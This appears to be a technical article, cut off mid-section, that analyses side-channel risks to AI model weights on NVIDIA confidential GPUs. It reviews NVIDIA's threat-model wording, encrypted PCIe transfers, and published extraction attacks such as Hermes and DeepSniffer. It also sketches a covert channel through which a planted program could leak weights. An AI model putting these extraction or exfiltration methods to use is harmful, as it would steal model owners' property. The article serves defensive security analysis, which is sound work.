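# Side-channel attacks outside the guarantees of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing

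## How a confidential GPU works and what a side channel is

Confidential computing is a group of hardware features that protect data while a processor is working on it. Encrypting files on a disk or messages on a network has been routine for decades, but a program needs its data in readable form to compute on it, so whoever ran the machine could copy that data out of memory. Intel and AMD addressed this for ordinary processors (CPUs) by adding support for confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software on a larger physical one. The CPU encrypts a confidential VM's memory and isolates it from the host, which the design treats as untrusted. The host includes the physical machine's operating system, its administrators, and the hypervisor, which is the program that runs the VMs.

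NVIDIA brought confidential computing to the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, with its Hopper generation in 2023. A confidential GPU is an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, Hopper or later, with confidential computing mode switched on.

For companies that train models, the most important secret is the weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy when combined with a description of the model's structure. These companies often keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, but some customers do not want to send their data there. Under NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for confidential inference, the provider instead ships the encrypted model to machines that the customer controls, and the customer runs it without being able to read it. On its developer blog, NVIDIA names theft of the weights by the infrastructure's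 owner as the provider's biggest risk. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already protect weights this way on customers' premises, using GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the part of the 2026 architecture that sets out who has to trust whom, has a single line excluding side channels and physical attack from the promise. Following the weights from the disk to the chip helps show what that line leaves unprotected.

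### The path of the weights

The provider first encrypts the weights and builds the disk image from which the confidential VM will start. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, that image contains the program that serves the model, the GPU libraries and some start-up code, with remote login disabled. The encrypted weights can be included in the image, kept on encrypted storage or downloaded later. Anyone who copies them at this stage cannot read them without the key, which a key-management service stores with the provider's policy on when to release it.

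The operator of the machine then starts the confidential VM and gives it a GPU by pass-through, which assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies that virtual machines do not share a GPU under this arrangement. Next, the GPU and NVIDIA's driver inside the VM agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard procedure that works even when others can read the messages. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study that reconstructed much of the H100's undocumented design by intercepting traffic between its software and hardware, lists the 44 keys that the GPU and driver derive from that secret. Each key is reserved for a particular engine and type of traffic.

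The VM receives the model key only after attestation, a signed hardware report that lets a remote party check which device, firmware and settings are running. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier first issues a fresh random number. Software in the VM collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU, adds measurements of the VM's own software, and binds all of it to that number so that old evidence can't be reused. The measurements are hashes, short digests that change if anyone alters the measured code. The GPU's part of the evidence relies on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture, as described in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The verifier compares everything with a list of approved values, and the key service sends the model key into the VM only if they match.

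This check verifies what software is running and on what hardware, but not whether the software is free of bugs. It also does not affect the signals the machine gives off.

With the key, the VM decrypts the weights into its own memory, where programs inside the VM can read them but the host cannot. The GPU cannot read them there either, because the CPU blocks devices from the VM's private pages. Encrypted data therefore passes between the confidential VM and the GPU through a bounce buffer, which is shared, unprotected memory. The VM encrypts the weights again, under one of the session keys, and places them in the buffer piece by piece. The host can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext. The cipher (AES-GCM with a 256-bit key) also attaches a tag to each piece so that any alteration can be detected. Both ends count the messages so that the receiver rejects a replayed one.

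The GPU's copy engines fetch each piece over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-in devices. They check the tag and decrypt the piece into the protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host and other devices cannot read in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a transfer rate of roughly 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU over this route. At that speed, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on one of their B200s would take about 18 seconds. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a successor to the bounce buffer, in which a compatible CPU and a Blackwell GPU encrypt the PCIe link itself. The machine Asad and Grunseid tested still used the bounce buffer.

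Engineers split a model too large for one GPU across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link between GPUs. Whether that traffic is encrypted depends on the GPU generation.

### Plaintext inside the package

Once the weights are in the protected region, the GPU computes on them as plaintext. On the H100 they are also stored in memory as plaintext, because NVIDIA does not encrypt the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and relies on access control to keep the host out.

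The company's reason is the packaging. NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on the H100 describes the GPU and its HBM as sharing a single package, and sets the goal of stopping "basic" physical attacks, meaning those that use interposers, which are recording devices inserted into a connection such as a PCIe slot. There is no slot or socket between the processor and memory in the same package, so an ordinary interposer can't be inserted there. Reading the HBM directly would require opening the package and probing the connections inside. Gu and colleagues list this among the sophisticated attacks outside the threat model, and add that it has a high chance of destroying the chip. The argument seems reasonable for an attacker with common tools, but how much money and effort an attacker will spend depends on what the weights are worth.

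The same logic fits the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which keeps its memory in separate chips outside the GPU package. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to that memory, according to its release notes (2025). The worked example of the 2026 architecture uses this card, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*.

Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their on-package HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 does. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA, describe encrypted NVLink as a Blackwell improvement but do not list encrypted HBM. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they were measuring speed and assumed the security guarantee held. The safest reading is that HBM is plaintext on Hopper and that public sources do not settle the question for Blackwell. Memory encryption matters less for side channels than one might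 expect, because the arithmetic units need plaintext either way.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power draw, from which an observer can infer secret data or activity. Encryption hides the contents of a message, but an observer can still see that someone sent it, when, and usually how long it was. Encryption also doesn't hide how much electricity the processor draws while working on the contents.

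Gu and colleagues found a small side channel on the H100. They logged 4,394 encrypted transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor over the life of a confidential VM, and compared how long transfers of different sizes took. Size made little difference from 8 to 256 bytes, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took substantially longer. An observer who timed them could therefore tell a large transfer from a small one without decrypting anything. The leak is modest, since the size of a control message reveals much less than the contents of a model would. The pattern is typical, though, because the observer only watches the victim's normal work and learns only what that work reveals.

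A covert channel is the same kind of signal, used deliberately by a program that holds the secret to send it to a cooperating receiver. For example, a program planted inside the confidential VM could read the decrypted weights. In principle, it could then make a large transfer for every 1 and a small one for every 0, and an accomplice on the host could recover the bits by timing the transfers. Gu and colleagues did not build such a channel. The timing difference is the same as in a side channel, but the planted program already has the weights and needs only a way to get them out. It would need the covert channel only if network rules or an audit prevented it from sending the file directly.

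Attack papers often give a channel's strength in bits per second, measured with a sender that the researchers wrote themselves. That figure describes how fast an insider could smuggle data out. An outsider watching an honest inference server should expect much less, and may learn nothing about the weights, because no program on the server is deliberately sending them. Attestation also makes it hard to plant such a sender, because adding a program to the approved image changes the measurements, and the key service then withholds the key. Attestation would not catch a malicious component that the provider had built into the image and approved, perhaps inside a third-party library, because the measurements would match.

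### Four observers

Who is placed to pick up a signal varies a good deal between attacks, and four positions cover the published cases.

The host administrator can observe the most. According to NVIDIA's trust table, the platform operator controls the physical machine, its firmware, storage, networking and monitoring, and is denied only the unencrypted weights, the model keys and the decrypted memory. Gu and colleagues add that this adversary can record or tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, flash the GPU's firmware and move GPUs from one confidential VM to another. The administrator can also inspect every encrypted piece in the bounce buffer and see when it arrives.

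Another tenant on the same hardware has no such privileges. It rents a separate virtual machine and can measure little beyond the behaviour of its own programs, which may slow down when a neighbour is busy. Contention is the measurable slowdown when two programs use the same hardware resource at once, and many attacks on shared GPUs start from it. With pass-through, tenants do not share a GPU, but they can still share the rest of the machine. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA announced support for several confidential VMs on one Hopper machine, each with its own GPU.

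A person with physical access can use an antenna or a current probe to measure the GPU's signals, which confidential mode does not appear to disguise. Asad and Grunseid found that turning the mode on left the GPU's energy use unchanged, or slightly lower where the chip spent longer waiting for data, though they measured total energy and not the fine-grained traces an attacker would want. In a public cloud, the person with access might be a technician with a few minutes at the rack, but in the setting for which NVIDIA wrote its 2026 architecture, the customer may own the building, employ the host administrator and have as much time as it wants.

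The remote user of the model's interface has no direct access to the machine, but sends prompts, receives answers and can measure how long each answer takes. Asad and Grunseid name the hypervisor, the host operating system, other tenants and people with physical access as the parties that could read an unprotected model. They leave out the remote user, which is reasonable when the defense is memory encryption, since it can do little about someone the service is supposed to answer.

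### Weights against architecture details

Attacks also differ in what they recover, and "model extraction" can refer to very different things in different papers. Architecture details describe the model's structure, such as the types, number and sizes of its layers, but don't include the weights, which are the learned numbers. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference describes the model owner as typically owning both the architecture and the weights. An owner may well want to keep both secret, though the two losses differ greatly in severity.

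A model's weights take up far more data than a description of its architecture. NVIDIA benchmarked its confidential mode on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. Those weights total about 397 gigabytes, more than two B200s can hold. A description of the model's architecture fits in a text file of a few kilobytes, around a hundred million times smaller. A slow, noisy signal might plausibly carry that text file.

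Stealing the weights also differs from stealing only the architecture in what the thief can do afterwards. Someone with both the weights and the architecture can run the model the same day, adapt it, and remove restrictions that the provider trained into it. Someone with only the architecture still has to assemble the training data and pay for the training run, which accounts for most of the cost. The architecture may save a rival some experiments or help an attacker plan a more precise measurement, but stealing it is worth nothing if the developer has already published it.

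Side channels also tend to reveal a model's architecture rather than its weights, for a physical reason. The time a GPU needs to multiply two matrices depends heavily on their dimensions and hardly at all on the numbers in them, so timing and traffic volume tend to reveal the shapes of layers. To recover a weight, an observer needs a signal that varies with its value, and a model can have billions of weights. Power draw and electromagnetic emissions do vary somewhat with the values a chip is processing, so they are more serious candidates for recovering weights. Many attacks do not recover even the architecture and only perform fingerprinting, which means recognising which known program or model is running from its side-channel trace. Fingerprinting works only for models that the attacker has already been able to run and record, so it cannot by itself give anyone a model they did not have.

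## What NVIDIA's documents exclude and what they claim to block

NVIDIA published a threat model for its first confidential GPU in July 2023 but didn't clearly state that its guarantees exclude side channels until June 2026. In between, the company described several protections under the heading "Side-Channel Attacks", while some of its more promotional pages didn't mention side channels. A model provider who reads all of these documents will learn that side channels are excluded but won't find a list of which ones remain open.

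### The white papers of 2023 and 2025

NVIDIA's July 2023 white paper on the H100 sorts attacks into two lists. The in-scope list contains software attacks, basic physical attacks, cryptographic attacks, and attempts to roll software back to an older version or replay old data. The out-of-scope list contains only "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, which means stopping the machine from working. Nertney and Mandakolathur kept both lists in the August 2025 revision, which added Blackwell.

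Side channels appear on neither list, and it is unclear where they belong. NVIDIA's example of a basic physical attack is an interposer on a PCIe or memory bus. Holding an antenna near the GPU requires no interposer, but it may not be a very sophisticated attack either. Timing attacks are even harder to place. A neighbour who times their own programs doesn't touch the hardware or deny anyone service, so on a literal reading this is a software attack, which the white papers put in scope. A reader in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that NVIDIA's guarantees covered it.

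The section headed "Side-Channel Attacks" doesn't settle the matter, because it is about the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians use the BMC remotely to open a virtual desktop, update firmware, control the power, and read information about the GPU such as its temperature and performance counters. An attacker who got into it would have ordinary administrative access and wouldn't need to infer anything from faint signals. In 2023 NVIDIA called it a "sideband", meaning a management path that runs beside the main one. The 2025 revision replaced that word with "side channel". NVIDIA seems to have used the two terms interchangeably, and probably did not have timing, power draw or emissions in mind.

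In confidential mode, the GPU closes every management path that could reach a tenant's data and limits the remaining paths to anonymous information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging electronic components. Neither white paper lists which readings count as health information. Temperature probably does. If power draw does too, the host can still read a coarse version of the signal that someone could measure with a current probe.

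Some of the broader claims in these papers conflict with the details. In 2023 NVIDIA named NVLink alongside PCIe as a connection that an attacker might tap, and wrote that the GPU has encryption engines "across all its ingress/egress paths". The 2025 revision no longer names NVLink there but keeps the claim about encryption on every path. A few pages earlier in the same revision, Nertney and Mandakolathur state that traffic between Hopper GPUs over NVLink "remains unencrypted". NVIDIA warned in the 2023 paper that early-access software might not support every claim in it, which may excuse the original claim but not its repetition in the revision.

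### Performance counters and the developer-tools mode

One protection in the white papers does address a side channel in the usual sense. Performance counters are hardware registers that count events such as memory accesses or link traffic, and programmers use them to diagnose slow code. An attacker could use them to infer what someone else's code is doing, since a layer with larger matrices generally moves more data. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that counters "could be used to infer the behavior of the device", and NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode. Some published attacks on shared GPUs and on NVLink read counters, so disabling them removes a condition those attacks need.

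Disabling the counters does not remove the activity they count, and anyone who can time an operation accurately may still notice contention. Confidential mode does make one common timing method unreliable. In its *Secure AI Operations Guide*, NVIDIA (2025) describes measurements of the time between CUDA events, which are markers that a program places in the GPU's queue of work, as inaccurate and not recommended. But programs can use another clock. FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines for language models, times several versions of each routine to pick the fastest. According to NVIDIA, it now reads the GPU's global timer register in confidential mode and gets accurate comparisons.

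Software inside the confidential VM therefore has access to a precise clock. With pass-through, that software belongs to the victim, so the clock is more useful to a program planted in the VM than to a neighbouring tenant. The host doesn't need it, because it can time PCIe traffic with its own clock.

The operations guide also rules out two features for sharing a GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one chip into partitions, and the Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a chip at once. NVIDIA lists both as unsupported and doesn't suggest that it left them out for security. Excluding them may well protect a tenant from its neighbours more than the counter lockout does, because it stops them from sharing a chip. The exclusion might not be permanent. In 2023 NVIDIA listed assigning part of a GPU to a virtual machine among the uses that the H100 would support in confidential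 mode, so it makes sense for a provider to recheck with each release.

Developers still need performance counters to tune their code, so NVIDIA provides a third setting besides on and off, called CC-DevTools. NVIDIA's descriptions of it conflict. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, all the encryption and the bounce buffers stay on, and only access to the counters changes. In a blog post from the H100's early-access period, NVIDIA describes a partial mode "with security protections disabled and performance counters enabled". The white paper is later and more specific, so it probably describes current software more accurately. A provider can avoid the question by tuning its code on a GPU that holds no valuable weights.

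The mode matters to a provider because the host chooses it. The hypervisor can set it with a command over PCIe, and an administrator can set it through the BMC. A dishonest operator could prepare a GPU in developer-tools mode and hope that nobody checks the mode. The operator could not switch after the weights had arrived, because a change of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets. The reset destroys the session keys and locks the GPU's memory until the firmware has erased the contents.

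Attestation addresses the operator who switches the GPU to developer-tools mode beforehand, because the GPU's signed report shows when that mode is on. The provider still has to write a key-release policy that rejects it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, warns more generally that if a system can decrypt weights inside an environment running in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the protected environment.

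### The exclusion of June 2026

NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models has two editions, one for virtual machines that the customer hosts and one for Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs across many servers. NVIDIA last updated the virtual-machine edition on June 1, 2026, and the Kubernetes edition carries the same date. In the virtual-machine edition, the *Trust & Threat Model* ends its list of things the design does not protect against with "side channels, or physical attack". The *Trust & Threat Model* for Kubernetes contains the same phrase.

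The other items on the list are a malicious image from the model provider, vulnerable serving code inside the VM, an application that logs customers' data, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system. Responsibility for each of these falls naturally to a party in NVIDIA's table of responsibilities, such as the provider for its own image. The table doesn't mention side channels, so the two companies in a deployment would have to decide between themselves who should limit them.

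NVIDIA's exclusion of physical attacks is also broader than it used to be. In the white papers, NVIDIA excluded only sophisticated physical attacks and promised that interposers could not leak data or code, whereas the 2026 wording has no such qualifier. PCIe traffic is still encrypted, and an interposer would still record ciphertext, but NVIDIA now promises less about a machine that may stand in a customer's own building.

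NVIDIA also qualifies its claim about what is blocked, writing that people with privileged access shouldn't be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". Reading a VM's memory from the hypervisor would be normal platform control, but timing its encrypted transfers or measuring electric current arguably would not.

It is less clear whether the promise covers architecture details. NVIDIA's table lists "model internals" as off limits to both the end user and the company that owns the input data, but the platform operator's row has no such entry. On a customer's premises, the data owner and the operator may be the same company, so the table does not settle whether that company may learn the model's layer sizes.

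NVIDIA does not divide "side channels" into types. The term may cover timing, power draw, electromagnetic emissions and contention on the links between chips, but neither the threat-model pages nor the company's related pages name any of these. In the Kubernetes edition, *Limitations and Open Questions* is a short paragraph that refers readers to a list in NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers. That list covers matters such as supported software and how to assign GPUs. As of November 2026, the landing page of NVIDIA's documentation hub describes who is trusted in three kinds of deployment but names no side channel.

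The hub also distinguishes the case of an AI lab that runs its own software on dedicated hosts. The lab trusts that software and its own administrators, so only the owner of the infrastructure stays outside the boundary. Signals visible only to the host software then matter much less, but physical signals matter as much as before if the infrastructure's owner can reach the machine.

NVIDIA comes closest to naming particular side channels in its guidance for operators on keeping tenants apart. *Workload Isolation* lists "resource-contention attacks" and "CPU cache line leaks" among the things a hypervisor should defend virtual machines against. This is sensible advice for an ordinary cloud, where tenants trust the operator and worry about each other. The owner of a confidential VM does not trust the hypervisor, and so cannot count on the operator having applied the recommended settings. The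 guidance also does not identify which channels confidential mode leaves open.

NVIDIA explicitly declines to promise protection against side channels as a class, and its documents don't give a more detailed list. The exclusion does not mean that NVIDIA has found a working attack through any particular channel. It also doesn't mean that the hardware has become weaker since 2023, because the later documents describe a whole deployment, while the white papers mostly describe a GPU. A provider has to consult the published attacks to find out which channels are practical to exploit.

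Several other NVIDIA pages promise much more than the threat model does. NVIDIA describes "absolute IP protection from the host" in the container architecture, where the intellectual property is the model. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* says that administrators with full system privileges "cannot access the data or models running inside the enclave". NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application bugs, denial of service, software-only isolation, and network and storage security as risks outside the design, but it does not list side channels.

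NVIDIA claims less in its licence terms than in its marketing. The terms, last modified in September 2026, have customers recognize that "no technology is absolutely secure". In a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, aims only to make theft by a platform's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". That goal leaves room for an attack that works but is too expensive to be worthwhile. Where NVIDIA's pages conflict, the June 2026 threat model is the better guide, because NVIDIA wrote it for a proprietary model on somebody else's machine.

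In its container architecture, NVIDIA also puts most physical attacks out of scope and recommends keeping the servers in physically secure data centres. If a provider ships its model weights to a customer, the people who secure the data centre may be the same people the provider wants to keep away from the weights.

### Whether encrypting commands prevents side-channel attacks

An early claim by NVIDIA is hard to reconcile with the later exclusion. In the H100 blog post, NVIDIA says that confidential mode encrypts command buffers (which hold the instructions that the VM sends to the GPU), synchronization signals, error metadata and other internal driver data, and that encrypting these "prevents side-channel attacks on the user data".

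The claim is reasonable if it refers to the contents of the messages. Encryption prevents the host from reading the command buffers, which show which routines the VM launches, in what order and with what settings. Those details would reveal much of a model's architecture, and possibly something about a user's input, even without access to the weights or the prompt.

NVIDIA also closed a subtler leak. If the cipher depended only on the key, two identical messages would produce identical ciphertext, and the host could recognise a repeated command without being able to read it. The GPU and the driver therefore combine the key with a 96-bit number called an initialization vector, which changes with every message, so identical messages produce different ciphertext.

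Gu and colleagues found that an observer can still tell large encrypted transfers from small ones on the H100 by timing them, so "prevents" is too strong as a general statement. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that NVIDIA's engineers were describing particular leaks they had closed, while the 2026 architecture excludes all others from its guarantees.

NVIDIA has known about this kind of measurement for some time. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reported the security findings in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the H100 study, to the company's product security team. The threat-model pages of June 2026 don't mention the timing leak or any other published attack, so an outsider can't tell from them whether NVIDIA regards the leak as a bug to fix or as already covered by the exclusion.

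### The CPU and the Anthropic paper

The 2026 exclusion applies to the whole deployment, including the CPU. The confidential VM decrypts the weights in its own memory before sending them to the GPU, so a leak on the CPU side could be just as damaging as one on the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the CPU side to Intel and AMD. They describe data in the VM's memory as secured "with facilities provided by the CPU vendors", and some of confidential mode's defenses as inherited from those companies. NVIDIA's claims about counters and management paths concern its own chip, so a provider needs separate answers from the CPU's maker about side channels and about physical attacks on the memory attached to the CPU.

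Pattern Labs and Anthropic count "protections against side-channel attacks" as part of the isolation that CPU hardware provides, alongside encrypted memory and disabled debugging. They also list side-channel attacks among the systemic risks, meaning flaws in components that the builder of a service has to rely on. The two passages are compatible because the protections can fail. On the CPU, the risk is an attack on the memory isolation through the cache or another side channel. On the AI chip, it is that an attacker could use side channels to discover what the isolated memory contains.

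They add that some systemic risks may be out of scope but don't specify which. Their account is more specific than NVIDIA's about where an attack might occur, but neither account separates timing from power or emissions.

For systemic risks, they advise watching for newly disclosed vulnerabilities and installing patches promptly. For models that need the highest security, they also pass on a recommendation from RAND, a research institute, to employ experts who look for unknown flaws. This advice makes good sense for a bug in firmware or a driver, but it helps less with a signal that comes from the chip's normal operation, such as a rise in power draw when the GPU has more work to do.

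Pattern Labs and Anthropic also ask for more than NVIDIA promises. They say the model's owner wants both the weights and the architecture to stay confidential, and needs defenses against attempts to reverse-engineer either one from the running model. By that standard, a side channel that revealed only the number and sizes of the layers would be a breach.

The gap is wider for physical attacks. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic use as a benchmark, defines five security levels. The top two are for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, and they address attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable nation states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires the confidential environment to protect against physical attacks at those levels. NVIDIA's June 2026 architecture does not cover physical attacks.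 A provider whose model needs either level therefore could not meet the requirement by shipping encrypted weights to a customer and relying on that architecture alone. It would have to add physical protection that the customer can't remove, or keep the machines in a building it controls.

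## What the host can see on the link between CPU and GPU

A model's weights cross the PCIe link between CPU and GPU every time the server starts, and the host can observe all traffic on that link. Before confidential GPUs existed, this traffic was in plaintext, and researchers showed that an attacker could copy a whole model from it. NVIDIA's encryption stops that attack but doesn't hide the number, length or timing of messages. Another attack from the same period recovered a model's architecture from similar information.

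### Attacks on unencrypted links

In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), Hu, Liang and colleagues recovered details of a neural network's architecture without reading any data. They republished the attack in 2020 as DeepSniffer. Their attacker owns one copy of a device, such as a car's computer, and probes two of its connections. On the PCIe link, the attacker can see how much data the CPU copies across, and when each kernel (a small program that performs one step of the computation on the GPU) starts and finishes. On the bus between the GPU and its memory chips, the attacker can see the address and time of every access, and whether it was a read or a write.

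A single layer can run as ten or more kernels, and different kinds of layer often produce kernels that look alike. Classifying each kernel separately gave the wrong answer about 30% of the time. A method from speech recognition did much better. Speech software uses the likely order of words to correct the ones it recognised poorly, and layers also tend to follow a familiar order.

The researchers trained their system on thousands of randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known image classifiers. They measured error as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted list of layers, divided by the length of the true list. The error was 2% for VGG16, 4% for ResNet34 and 13% for a large NASNet model.

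The attack then used memory addresses to work out how the layers were connected, since a layer that reads what an earlier layer wrote must take its input from that layer. It inferred the layers' sizes from the volume of reads and writes. In a full demonstration on ResNet18, several sets of dimensions still fitted the observations, all within the right family of networks. The attack recovered no weights, but Hu and colleagues built stand-in models from the architecture and used them to design images that ResNet18 would misclassify in a chosen way. This worked 75.9% of the time, against 43% with stand-ins from the general ResNet family.

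These results come from an emulated attack. Hu and colleagues ran the networks on an NVIDIA K40 and took measurements with nvprof, NVIDIA's profiling tool, instead of probing a bus. Real probes would probably give noisier data, though the method tolerated some noise. With 30% random error in the read and write volumes, the error in the list of layers rose from about 8% to 16%.

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tapped a real PCIe link and read everything on it. Their attacker is a customer who pays a yearly licence fee for a model that runs on the customer's own machine, which is very close to the situation NVIDIA's 2026 architecture is meant for. They assumed the provider had protected both the host and the GPU well and left only the link in plaintext.

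The team recorded the traffic of three GeForce graphics cards with a commercial protocol analyser, an instrument that engineers normally use to debug PCIe devices. They first ran models they already knew, in order to learn the format of the GPU's commands and which kernel belongs to which type of layer. They then recorded the victim model while it classified a single image. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, but those contained the whole model:

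- The kernels' binary code identified the type of each layer.
- The arguments that the CPU passed to the kernels gave most of the layers' settings, such as the number of filters.
- The memory addresses in the commands showed which layer fed which.
- The weights crossed the link as plain numbers.

Rebuilding each model took between 5 and 17 minutes, and the copies matched the originals' accuracy exactly on 10,000 test images. The three models were small image classifiers, the largest with about 15 million weights. A 500-megabyte model produced slightly more traffic than the analyser's memory could hold. Zhu and colleagues suggested buying a larger analyser or recording the model in parts, so a larger model seems to require more equipment or effort to copy, but its size doesn't prevent the attack.

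### What encryption takes away

Every important step of Hermes needs plaintext. On a confidential GPU, the analyser should record ciphertext instead of the kernel code, the arguments, the addresses inside commands and the weights. It could still sort the packets and measure how much data went each way, because the driver encrypts the data before the hardware wraps it in packets. Zhu and colleagues named encrypting PCIe traffic as the first possible defense, and noted that ordinary GPUs of the time lacked the hardware for it. Wang and Oswald list the same remedy in their survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

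Hu and colleagues designed DeepSniffer to work "even when data is encrypted", so it uses addresses and data volumes and never looks at contents. The packaging of an H100 or a B200 provides most of the protection against it, because the attack got its data volumes and layer connections from the memory bus, which runs inside the package on those GPUs. It got only kernel timing and the sizes of copies from PCIe. Hu and colleagues did not report how well the attack works with PCIe alone, but it would keep only one of its six measurements, the kernels' running times, and would lose its method of finding connections between layers.

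The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is a harder case because its memory chips are outside the GPU package. NVIDIA describes transactions between the GPU and that memory as encrypted, but an attacker might still be able to read the addresses. If so, encrypting the contents would not stop an attack like DeepSniffer. The attacker would have to probe very fast memory lines on the circuit board and would need a new recogniser, since Hu and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models. Still, NVIDIA uses this card in its worked example for machines on a customer's premises, so a provider has good reason to ask NVIDIA whether the addresses can be read.

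### What an H100 leaves visible

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied what the host can still observe when confidential mode is on. They used a server with eight H100s and AMD processors. Their platform did not support several confidential GPUs at once, so they assigned only one H100 to a confidential VM.

The researchers modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver inside the VM to log each message and the key that protected it. For the closed-source parts of the software, they substituted a modified copy of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and logged each call NVIDIA's code made to it. They also examined shared memory from the hypervisor. A real attacker on the host would have only the hypervisor's view, and would have to interpret it without the logs from inside the VM.

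Gu and colleagues found six paths by which data travels between the VM and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver calls to the GPU's control processor | Set-up and resource-management commands | Plaintext headers and queue positions, but not the commands themselves |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Small reads and writes of GPU memory | Time taken, which varies with size |
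| Memory-fault reports | Details of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Queue pointers and completion signals of one set-up channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands that erase freed GPU memory | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, user data, kernels and launch settings | Unknown, because the software is closed |

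Gu and colleagues used NVIDIA's developer kit to decode 1,588 types of command in the driver calls. The driver encrypts the body of each call but leaves the header in plaintext, including a sequence number and the number of queue slots the message occupies. The positions of the next read and write in the queue are also in plaintext. According to the team, if a message takes up more than one slot, the host can identify its type with high accuracy without decrypting it. The host can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder calls. The researchers describe this as a partial loss of integrity and don't report using it to extract anything.

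These headers matter more if they also accompany each kernel launch, but the sources disagree on whether they do. Asad and Grunseid write that every kernel submission goes through the control processor. If that is right, the host could count the launches for each output token. Since a model repeats similar kernels in each layer, the host might be able to use the count to estimate roughly how many layers the model has.

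Gu and colleagues report instead that the control processor communicates only with the kernel-mode driver, while CUDA's own software launches kernels through other engines. They observed that the keys this software requested belonged to those other engines. Their account is therefore better supported for the H100, though Asad and Grunseid tested a newer GPU. On an H100, the plaintext headers probably reveal set-up and memory management but not the individual layers.

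The timing difference between large and small transfers is a fairly narrow leak. The team logged 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes), none larger than 4,096 bytes. Even at the maximum size, they would have totaled about 18 megabytes, far too little to include a large language model's weights. The researchers also appear to have measured the times in the modified driver inside the VM. They expect that an attacker could observe the same difference from the host by watching the control processor's queue, which seems likely, but the paper does not describe testing this.

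The exposed completion signals are semaphores, small values in memory that one side changes to signal that a job is done. They belong to the GPU's security processor, which can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. Gu and colleagues don't know why NVIDIA built it that way. For unified memory, only one channel is exposed. It sets up 16 further pairs of channels, and NVIDIA keeps their queues in the protected region and encrypts the commands sent to them. An attacker could change the exposed pointers to direct the security processor to different commands, but the processor checks a signature on each command and should reject forged ones.

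When the driver scrubs GPU memory, it signs the erase commands but doesn't encrypt them. The host can see when the VM frees GPU memory and might be able to estimate how much, because the driver splits large requests into chunks. A server that keeps one model loaded for weeks rarely frees the memory that holds the weights, so this leak probably reveals more about the workload than about the model. Newer drivers create an encryption key for memory scrubbing but don't use it, and Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the commands later. They rate the leak from fault reports as low risk because faults are rare.

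The team also scanned the GPU's control registers, which the host reaches through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. They read the whole window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 fields, or 7.94% of the reads, returned a non-zero value. With it on, 1,042 fields did, and 99.78% of the reads returned zero.

NVIDIA does not publish what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the 1,042 fields are sensitive and asked NVIDIA to explain them. The host can use the same window to read the pointer that moves with each memory fault. At least one visible register therefore changes with what the GPU is doing, which is some reason for concern. The published scan doesn't show how many others change while a model is running, a number that would matter more to an attacker than the total.

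### The closed software that moves the weights

Weights travel over the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues could learn the least about. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for running general programs on a GPU, and the part that copies data and launches kernels is closed-source. They wrote a small test program and watched CUDA from outside as it ran. They saw CUDA request keys for the copy engines, one for each direction, and keys for encrypting and signing data sent to the security processor. They also logged CUDA's calls to the encryption library.

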